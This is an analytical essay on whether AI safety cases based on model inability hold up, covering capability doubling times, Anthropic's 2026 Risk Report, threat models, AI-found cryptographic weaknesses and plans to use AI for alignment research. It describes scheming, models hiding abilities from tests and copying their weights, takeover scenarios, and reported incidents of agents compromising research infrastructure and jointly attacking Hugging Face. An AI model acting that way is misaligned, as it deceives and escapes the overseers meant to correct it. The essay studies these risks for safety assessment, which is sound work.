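A model that fails a test may still be able to do the task, because the testers may have used it badly. Barnett and Thiergart's best example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of them. The Naptime project then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. If a company had set its limit at 20 per cent, four times the original score, the model would have passed that limit without any further training.

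Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. They are right that tests can't prove a limit, but a model's failure can still be evidence of one. If skilled testers retrain a model for a task and, after months of work, still can't get it through the easy parts, Larkfield has some reason to think the student won't either.

For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept a version of this, in which testers have to find more of what the model can do than an attacker could, but not everything. Larkfield's staff can use a version of the model without safety training, and the student can't. Their advantage over a government's hackers is much smaller, and they lose most of it if someone steals the weights. It is harder to set a limit on what an AI acting on its own could do, since it might use abilities that no human tester has found.

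Tests also stop being informative as models improve, as Anthropic's best task-based ones had by August. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that most of the company's tests of autonomous work were already uninformative by its first Risk Report. The judgement about the model's abilities therefore rested mainly on the staff survey of only 16 people. Even if all 16 people in a random sample say that a model can't do their job, up to 17 per cent of their colleagues might disagree, at 95 per cent confidence. Without a way to measure its safety margin, a company can't calculate how long the margin will last.

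### Working out the expiry date

Suppose that a safety case fails once capability reaches *m* times its measured level, and that capability doubles every *d* months. After *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). The case expires when that factor equals *m*, which gives

t = d × log₂ m

With METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months for *d*, the margins last this long:

| Safety margin | Time until the case fails |
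| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months |
| 8 times | 10.8 months |
| 16 times | 14.4 months |

Each doubling of the margin adds 3.6 months, so a company that wants one safety case to hold for two or three years would need a very large margin.

The gaps between Anthropic's Risk Reports range from three to six months. At the growth rate METR measured, time horizons increase about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A safety case with a twofold margin would therefore hold for three months but fail before six.

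A safety case is also already old when it appears. Anthropic's August 2026 report described its models as they stood on 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated research section on 5 November. The 113 days between those dates are slightly longer than one doubling time. Suppose Larkfield reports every six months, takes a month to publish, and needs three months to build new safeguards once it knows the old argument has failed. Its margin then has to last ten months, so it must be a factor of 6.9. If better scaffolding could also double the measured capability, Larkfield needs a factor of about 14.

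Even companies that test honestly can run out of time to add safeguards. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

The formula assumes smooth growth and a useful warning. Many companies look for *precursor* abilities, which are easier and expected to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the two abilities may be so small that a model crosses it between tests, or a third improvement may produce both at once, in which case more frequent testing would not help.

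Time horizon is also a rough proxy for dangerous ability. METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks, so it is probably a better guide to hacking than to growing a pathogen, which also takes materials and skilled hands. The measure also uses a 50 per cent success rate, while attackers differ in how much failure they can tolerate. If a model succeeds at a longer task one time in ten, someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a success has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one. An attacker who will be arrested after the first failure needs a far more reliable model. Larkfield should measure the doubling time on the test its own argument uses if it has enough results, and otherwise use METR's.

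### Anthropic's argument of August 2026

A real safety case can depend on a model's inability to do something even if its title doesn't mention inability. In the misalignment section of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by deliberately acting against the company's intentions. The argument focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, which Anthropic considers slightly more capable overall. It covers eight routes to harm, such as a model secretly doing poor safety research, hiding flaws in code to help a later model, or copying its own weights out of the company.

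Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would affect a model's behavior in most situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, it breaks the risk into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

The last factor depends on monitoring and containment. Much of the argument about the other two assumes there are certain things the models can't yet do.

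Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", is the most important. These are abilities to deliberately undermine the company's oversight methods. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes tests in which the models do badly at complex reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising what they do, and misbehaving only on selected occasions. This is an inability argument within a larger argument. It has the same weak steps as Larkfield's and one more, because a model that was good enough at hiding things could hide that ability from the tests.

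According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this first one were false. For example, Anthropic considers unknown, pervasive misalignment very unlikely partly because it has found none in earlier models and thinks it would have noticed. That evidence would be much weaker if the models could hide misalignment.

Anthropic also relies on models' limited ability when it argues that misalignment confined to particular contexts would do little harm. A model would have to get many things right in succession to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and the company doesn't think current models can. This is reasonable for a model that often fails, but a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all. As an illustration, a model that manages each of ten independent steps 70 per cent of the time completes the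 whole plan about 3 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it completes the plan about 35 per cent of the time, roughly twelve times as often.

One heading in the report's limitations section is "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". Propensities are the ways models tend to behave. A sudden change would undermine the argument from earlier models, because experience with a weaker model shows little about a stronger one that behaves differently. It would also make the expiry formula useless, because there would be no steady doubling to count. The other limitations listed are that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that they might detect more often that they are being tested, and that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

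Only months earlier, Anthropic had seen a large jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that Model 2 shows no jump as big as that one. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk higher than for earlier models, said that mitigation work had to speed up, and listed observations that could change the assessment. By contrast, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) noted that in February much of the company's confidence in Opus 4.6 had rested on its continuity with earlier models.

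In August, Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's individual claims alone would have implied a very low risk, and that the company chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now but will become less likely to be true over time.

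That reading seems right. The report explicitly covers only the risk from present models, though it does consider how they might corrupt future ones. Relying on what present models can't do isn't a mistake if Anthropic makes the argument again for each new model.

Anthropic has already dropped one of its earlier capability claims. In its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it argued that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR reviewed the pilot and agreed that the risk was low, partly because of Opus 4's limited capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic still made claims of this kind in its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and its first full Risk Report. The main claims listed in the August report include none about long tasks. Anthropic was right to drop a claim that was becoming false, but its argument lost an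 independent source of support and now depends more on the models being bad at hiding things.

### Thirty years of safe flight

Engineers have before assumed that what held for earlier versions would hold for later ones, sometimes with fatal results. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

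The Nimrod Review (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for about thirty years. They treated the case as paperwork to confirm this, left many hazards unresolved, and misjudged the one that probably destroyed the aircraft, fuel leaking onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft had just refuelled in flight, but the Nimrod entered service in 1969 and the RAF only added that capability in 1982, during the Falklands War, so the early part of the safety record didn't cover it.

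Anthropic's report is much more self-critical, listing its own limitations and including a review by Claude. The two are alike only in arguing from experience. Thirty good years, or several well-behaved models, are evidence about the next version to the extent that it resembles the last.

At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, planners underestimated the size of the hazard. A plant's *design basis* is the set of events it must withstand. The original figure for a tsunami was 3.1 metres, based on a wave that reached a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. The operator, TEPCO, raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008, a TEPCO study based on a government earthquake assessment calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumptions, asked for more research and did not build new defences. TEPCO raised its estimate to 6.1 metres in 2009.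 The tsunami of 11 March 2011 reached about 14 or 15 metres and flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

The design basis assumed that no tsunami would exceed 6.1 metres. That estimate was wrong, but TEPCO also had too little in place for a wave above whatever limit it chose. Watertight rooms for the generators and their switchgear would probably have helped against a wave of almost any likely height, even without agreement on the forecast. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the sea off Fukushima was no more dangerous in 2011 than when TEPCO built the plant. Larkfield faces a hazard that is growing as well as uncertain, so it has more reason than TEPCO had to plan for the limit being exceeded.

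### Updating the case, or letting it expire

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the practice behind it. British nuclear engineers have used safety cases since 1965. In established practice, work on the case starts when design starts and continues until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases, by contrast, are written at release and rest on testers having found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not because the test flights didn't crash. They warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", which is what Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's safety case.

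They propose rebuilding AI safety cases on this older practice. A developer would identify hazards before training and record how it changed the design in response, for instance by removing training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons. This should make some arguments last longer. If Larkfield had kept certain knowledge out of its model, it could explain the low score, and better scaffolding would be less likely to raise that score. But AI developers understand how training choices affect a model's capabilities much less well than aircraft engineers understand why a wing holds, and a sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge for itself.

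Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that authors would look for danger instead of confirming safety. Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing both kinds of case side by side. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, which is a reason for caution about the format. Larkfield could still pay a second team to attack the argument, which would address the fault in the Nimrod case more directly than renaming the document would.

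Developers who revise a safety case throughout a system's life can add an expiry condition to settle what happens when a revision is late. Anthropic's pilot report came close to this by specifying which later models its argument covered, including Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Larkfield could write that its case lapses after three months, or sooner if a new model or scaffold helps with five stages out of ten. It would also have to say what happens then, such as suspending sales until somebody writes a new case, because otherwise staff would probably carry on under the old one.

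Outside reviewers can check whether a case has really been renewed, but they need time and access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The review appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the date the report described. At METR's pace, model improvement would have used up a margin of 1.8 by then.

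### Cases that companies may never make

Better methods may still not produce a convincing safety case. A *high-assurance* safety case shows a demanding reviewer that the risk is very low. There is a serious argument that companies are unlikely to make one for AI that outperforms the best human experts, at least if that AI arrives within a few years.

If the standard were a 0.25 per cent chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe over the company's lifetime, the company would have to protect its weights against the most capable states' most determined operations, which is extremely hard. It would also have to rule out *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims until it can act against them. If good results on all the available tests lowered the estimated probability of scheming to 3 per cent, and a scheming model would cause the catastrophe unless something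 stopped it, the company would still have to cut the risk by a factor of twelve. Earlier AI systems could speed up the research needed to do that, but the company would first need evidence that they weren't sabotaging it.

A company that couldn't make a safety case could stop development until it was able to. But that might take many years, and competitors would overtake it in the meantime. Anthropic's current policy, which makes only a heavily conditional promise to halt, is consistent with this prediction.

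The argument depends heavily on how likely scheming seemed before any tests. Someone who started with a much lower estimate could reach 0.25 per cent with the same evidence. The argument also assumes that governments won't impose the standard on every developer at once, and that no breakthrough will come in understanding what models are doing internally. None of these assumptions is certain, but a company can't base a safety case on the hope that one of them is wrong.

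Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm developers' reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They disagree more about how to respond to a bad result than about how to collect evidence. A company could more easily make a case that the risk is below 5 per cent than below 0.25 per cent. Its directors would need to decide in advance what to do if even the 5 per cent case fails, because otherwise they will be deciding with a finished model and customers waiting.

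## Do threat models hold attackers and AI at today's level?

Larkfield's case for selling its Level 2 model is about a student working alone who asks the model for advice. Before Larkfield can test anything, its threat model has to fix five variables: the attacker's skill and resources, the help the AI gives, the number of AI agents, the defenders' tools, and the baseline (what the attacker could do without Larkfield's model). The staff will naturally choose values that match the present. Any of those values becomes an assumed limit if the staff don't update it when the world changes.

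| Variable | Larkfield's choice | What could make it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | One student with basic training | The next model is useful to a well-funded team |
| AI's help | Answers to questions | The model plans the project and corrects mistakes |
| Number of agents | One | The student runs a hundred and divides the work |
| Defenders' tools | A filter that stops known tricks | Attackers use newer AI to find new tricks |
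| Baseline | A student with a search engine | Rivals release models as good as Larkfield's |

The attacker's skill and the AI's capability are hard to separate. A student whose model can do a specialist's share of the work can do something closer to what a team could, so assuming a limit on the attacker's skill partly means assuming a limit on the AI. This is already happening in hacking. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* says that finding and exploiting software flaws is becoming cheaper, faster and less dependent on scarce human expertise.

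Threat models often leave out the number of agents, because testers usually examine one model at a time. Measuring one agent accurately is not enough to predict what a group can do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had presumed to be isolated acted together in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) lists the attack among recent incidents.

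### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which differ mainly in the attacker they describe. A model meets the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist. In footnotes, Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes, and suggests there might be hundreds of these world-leading specialists.

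Like the threshold for automated research, these two have no upper limit, and by including two kinds of attacker, Anthropic avoids assuming that only amateurs matter. But Anthropic chose teams it considers realistic, and what is realistic depends partly on the AI available. In its table of thresholds, it mentions users backed by leading states only in the row on automated research.

The first threshold doesn't specify a baseline, so a reader can't tell whether "significantly help" means compared with a textbook, a search engine or a rival's model. For the second, Anthropic has to say what the team would otherwise need. One possible comparison, given in a footnote, is a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

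Suppose a team's chance of success is 2 per cent with the best AI of 2023 and rises by three percentage points with each new generation of models. (The numbers are invented.) Larkfield considers a rise of five points significant. If it compares each model with the previous generation, no model crosses that threshold, even though the team's chance reaches 32 per cent after ten generations. If it compares each model with the best AI of 2023 instead, the second generation crosses the threshold with a rise of six points.

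A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. If three rivals already sell equally helpful models, Larkfield would prevent little harm by withholding its own, but a comparison with 2023 can't show that. Anthropic's Risk Reports can therefore take competitors' models into account. A fixed baseline also becomes harder to test against over time. By 2030, Larkfield may struggle to find volunteers who were trained without any help from AI developed after 2023.

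Anthropic revised the second threshold on 26 May 2026, explaining on its update page only that the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". A threshold it had added in March 2025 was about AI that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The May 2026 wording names the shortage of specialists as the obstacle that AI would remove. This is easier to test, because testers can compare a model's work with a specialist's. But Anthropic describes that shortage as "currently" the primary barrier, so it will have to revisit the threshold if the main barrier changes.

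Anthropic also sets a fixed minimum for its own defences. It commits to filters at least as robust as its "initial Constitutional Classifiers", an early set of AI filters for dangerous requests and answers, and says it may do better. But a filter's robustness depends on who is attacking it. A filter that could withstand skilled people for weeks might fail within an afternoon if they had a much better AI. Anthropic admits that it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

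### How fast will someone find a better attack?

Cryptographers write unusually exact threat models. They estimate how many operations the best known attack needs, then choose keys that make that many operations infeasible. An attack that needs 2¹²⁸ operations would take about ten trillion years on a computer that does a billion billion a second. Cryptographers can easily allow for faster computers, since doubling the attacker's speed only takes away one power of two, but better attacks are much harder to plan for because nobody knows beforehand how much work they will save.

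Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported such a method in July. The company's researchers had used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, in the security company newsletter qtonicquantum, researchers had been free to try to break HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the model took about 60 hours, working in a multi-agent environment, and that the estimated work needed to attack HAWK's middle-sized version fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. That is about four trillion times less work, but still far more than anyone can do. The discovery did not affect any system in use.

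On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on *lattice cryptography*, which hides secrets in grids with many dimensions. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to protect data against future quantum computers. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one of the four papers describes a new attack and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

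A new panel of 21 experts, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack falls far short of breaking the US standards. The group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs a large quantum computer and, at the sizes people use, vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. For the smallest versions of the standards, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few. The attack does better only if designers enlarge one part of the scheme, because the computation it needs then grows more slowly.

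An attack can be a real advance and still be useless. For example, suppose an older attack on a scheme of size n takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one takes 2^(20(log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Older attack | New attack | New attack with 1.5 in place of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ | 2⁹⁶ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ | 2²⁵⁴ |

The new attack is impractical at size 256, but if researchers could reduce the 20 to 1.5, it would beat the older attack at the size people use. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will make the real standards any easier to break. The finding that the standards are not broken is therefore about November's attack, and a planner who needs them to last for decades has to consider improved versions too.

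Experts disagree about whether the result is good or bad news for lattices. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, calls it completely theoretical and somewhat reassuring, since AI companies are evidently examining the standards and this is the best they found. Anthropic, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), still ranks both standards among the strongest available but says the result lowers its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice they use. Both reactions are reasonable. An unsuccessful search is evidence that a scheme is strong, but how strong that evidence is depends on the ability of the model that searched, as with an inability argument.

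### What the migration plans took for granted

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US standards, responded on 3 December. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and that organisations should aggressively speed up their move to them. It also called for reassessing how long today's encryption will remain adequate. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also promised an earlier schedule for retiring that encryption.

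NIST had published the existing schedule only five weeks earlier, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how to replace methods that a quantum computer could break. The most sensitive federal systems have until the end of 2030 to change how they agree on secret keys. NIST's standards will disallow the old methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

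These dates imply a forecast about mathematics as well as quantum computers. An attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later, so if an organisation finishes migrating in m years and its data must stay secret for s years, the old encryption has to remain unbroken for m + s years. A hospital that sends a patient's record under the old encryption in 2035 and needs it to stay private for 20 years is relying on nobody finding a practical attack before 2055. That attack could come from a quantum computer or from a better method on an ordinary one.

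The second possibility became more pressing on 2 December, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). These discoveries are separate from the lattice papers, and the government has not said which systems they affect. Valsorda infers from the accompanying advice that the 256-bit elliptic curves used across the internet are broken or much weaker than people thought. If he is right and the attack works on ordinary computers, the schedule was tied to the wrong event.

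NIST's schedule was slow partly for practical reasons. Earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years, because organisations have to wait for compatible software, hardware and certificates (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). NIST warned in October that the federal deadlines left "little margin" (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). But some of the delay was a matter of priorities. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they were bringing their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

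At least one cryptographer had considered AI much earlier. When someone raised the subject on NIST's public forum in February 2023, Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, suggested looking at ChatGPT's chess, which he called "somewhat underwhelming". He was judging a future danger by the AI of the day. He also made a much better argument: cryptographers have misjudged how hard problems are before, but a faster way to solve a problem may not exist, in which case even future AI won't find one.

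This would be a real limit with a mechanism behind it, but cryptographers mostly assume that such problems are hard and seldom have a proof. CIRG mentions that OpenAI has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems, and that the refutation has already led to slightly faster attacks on some lattices, even without a quantum computer.

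### When it is safe to fix the variables

A threat model has to be specific or nobody can test it. If Larkfield wrote "any attacker, with any AI", it would not know whom to recruit for an experiment or what result would count as failure. Specific assumptions also help correct false alarms. For two weeks before the lattice papers appeared, people on social media claimed that AI had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods on the web. CIRG could assess the actual attack because the attack and the standards were both exact enough to calculate with.

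Defenders benefit from better AI as well. BISI reports that Anthropic's models found several serious flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then patched. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise argue that testing their models on cryptography can reveal weaknesses early, which gives defenders time to act.

This argument works when defenders get the better AI first and can make the repair before attackers catch up. A lead of a few months is enough for a browser maker, which can send out a patch within days, but far too short for a federal agency that finishes its migration in 2031. No later repair protects messages that an attacker has already recorded. Defenders also have to be free to look for weaknesses. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the National Security Agency has shut down the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed security clearances for any that continues. That may keep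 dangerous methods secret, but the companies point out that researchers elsewhere can carry on.

Planners can also prepare for faster repairs before they know what will break. CIRG advises combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, standardising more alternatives, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one scheme. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility the real measure of readiness, rather than faith in a single algorithm. Systems built this way are somewhat less efficient, but they can survive a discovery that their designers did not predict.

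Larkfield can likewise keep the student as its assumed attacker if it dates each of the five choices and repeats the experiment for every new model, changing one variable at a time, such as replacing the student with a funded team or using a hundred agents instead of one. If the student with a hundred agents gets useful help with seven of the ten laboratory stages, Larkfield has lost its reason for selling the model, even if the student with one agent still gets help with only three.

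## Can AI be able enough to help with safety and too weak to be dangerous?

Larkfield has no safeguards for a Level 4 model. But its Level 3 model is as capable as a good human researcher, so the company could have copies of it work on designing those safeguards. Several real research plans rely on AI labour in this way. They need an AI that is capable enough to do the research but can't take over, or doesn't want to, while it works.

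In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set out the best-known plan of this kind for *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. OpenAI wrote that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than they are. It therefore aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the project 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then.

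The company assumed that AI would pass through a stage at which it could do alignment research and people could still check that it was safe. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, so it did not assume that AI would stop at human level.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the remaining staff. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to the promised compute. One of them said OpenAI had never explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams. The episode shows how easily a company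 can underfund such a plan, but not whether the plan could have worked, because OpenAI never built the automated researcher.

OpenAI still has a version of the aim. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has met its goal of an AI research intern and is making strong progress towards the automated researcher planned for March 2028. Alignment, the whole purpose of the 2023 system, is only one of several uses for the new one. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. But people still set the priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI also admits it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself and stays aligned.

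### Two feedback loops

In a March 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI speeds up research on AI capabilities, which produces more capable AI. In the other, AI labour improves safety, so people can safely use more capable AI, which improves safety further. Safety here includes methods for making AI safe, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to slow development. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. If AI does most of the capabilities research while safety research still depends on slow, scarce humans, Carlsmith expects people to lose control of AI quickly unless they greatly slow its development.

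The sweet spot is the range of capability in which two conditions hold:

- AI is capable enough to radically improve safety, if people can get it to do the work.
- AI has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions that people have taken.

The second condition can hold even if AI doesn't have good intentions. It depends on people's precautions, so better computer security, for example, could raise the top of the range. The range may also start at different levels for different jobs, since AI might be able to help rival developers reach agreements before it can do alignment research.

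Carlsmith sets out a strategy in five steps:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it by taking better precautions.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI to do the safety work it is capable of.
4. Do a great deal of that work.
5. Hope that the situation is then much better.

The second step is for people to deliberately halt progress in this range, since Carlsmith doesn't expect it to stop there on its own. During a pause before the sweet spot, AI couldn't help much, and during a pause after it, people would be working with AI that could take over. This reasoning assumes that the world will accept only a limited amount of delay, and Carlsmith isn't sure that's true. An early pause might make later ones easier, because governments and companies would have had practice. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who rushes toward dangerous AI while promising to stop at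 the last second.

He also has doubts about the range itself. AI may become dangerous at or before the level where it becomes useful, in which case the range does not exist. Or the range may exist but be so narrow that AI passes through it too quickly for it to matter. By the same arithmetic as for an expiring safety case, a range that ends at four times the capability at which it begins would last about seven months at METR's latest doubling time. People may also fail to get good safety work out of AI capable of it, or not notice when AI has reached the range.

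Seven months could still be enough for a large amount of research. If Larkfield ran 1,000 copies of its Level 3 model day and night, they would do as much in seven months as one researcher working 40 hours a week would do in about 2,450 years. But if Larkfield has 50 senior scientists to check the results, each would have to check 49 years of work in those seven months.

People can check some kinds of this work better than others. In a follow-up essay, Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He is more worried about conceptual research, where people mostly have to evaluate arguments by thinking about them and often disagree. He hopes that automating the experimental and formal research will produce better ways of judging the conceptual research. That order makes sense, especially since METR found models worse than people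 at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Uneven abilities

It is hard to say whether AI is now both able enough to help with safety and too weak to disempower humanity. It does a large share of OpenAI's research work but little of the high-level planning, so it probably meets the first condition only in part. It is already dangerous in cybersecurity, where GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated a "critical" risk (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But that is well short of being able to disempower humanity, so AI probably still meets the second condition.

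Carlsmith worries that AI will have the abilities needed for capabilities research much earlier than those needed for safety research. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives some reason to think so in *An Alien Mind*, explaining that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Developers can measure whether new code makes a model train faster, but it is harder to measure whether a model has correctly judged another model's motives.

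A commenter on Carlsmith's March 2025 essay said that treating capability as a single quantity is an oversimplification, but a reasonable one in a toy model. The commenter was more doubtful about assuming a single limit on how capable an AI people can handle safely, because each developer has its own limit and its own most capable model, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he knew of these complications and had chosen a simpler model. That model is reasonable for explaining the idea, but a company that wants to stop in the sweet spot would need to know which abilities to measure and what its rivals are doing.

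### Could a company stay in the range?

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is some evidence about the second step. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra further, because the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the decline.

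So a company can slow down work on one model, at least briefly, but its researchers will find other uses for the chips. Carlsmith wants them to use the chips for safety research. If they improve a different model instead, the company may still leave the sweet spot.

Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and thinks that no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also writes that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular. A company could both slow down and defend against other AI by building a defensive AI of a certain strength and then stopping, but it would have to decide on that strength in advance, because otherwise each new rival model would be a reason to build a stronger one.

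### Smart enough to help, too weak to rebel

In an October 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, Joe Rogero argued that an AI able enough to help with safety is unlikely to be too weak to be dangerous. The post, *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, responds to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt about AIs that outperform the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people can do on a computer. Rogero thinks that AIs with this much ability, running as fast and in as many copies as models do, could be capable enough to take over the world.

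He also expects such AIs to understand their own motives. Any set of instructions contains conflicts and ambiguities, so an AI has to weigh competing aims to follow it. An AI that does this well and spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems would very probably notice where its own aims differ from its developer's.

A weaker AI might not be able to take over, but Rogero doubts that it could make meaningful progress on alignment. If some level of capability is both too weak to be dangerous and high enough to help, he expects it to be a small target that developers can't hit safely with current tools. He also expects the leading companies to go past it as they pursue more capable systems. Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to that prediction, since it claims that the company will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

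The essay *The Problem* gives another reason to doubt that AI will spend long near human level. It predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, and that strong AIs will be well outside the human range. If so, OpenAI's "roughly human-level" researcher may never exist. An AI with an odd mix of skills might still be useful without being able to take over, but people would find it harder to recognise when an AI met both conditions.

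### What Greenblatt conceded

Greenblatt replied in the comments and agreed with much of the objection. He does not claim that AI could do all safety research while being too weak to take over. If people handed the whole job to AI and stopped supervising it, the AI would almost by definition have the opportunity to take over. But he thinks weaker AIs can do a lot of helpful work before then and help people align the next, more capable systems.

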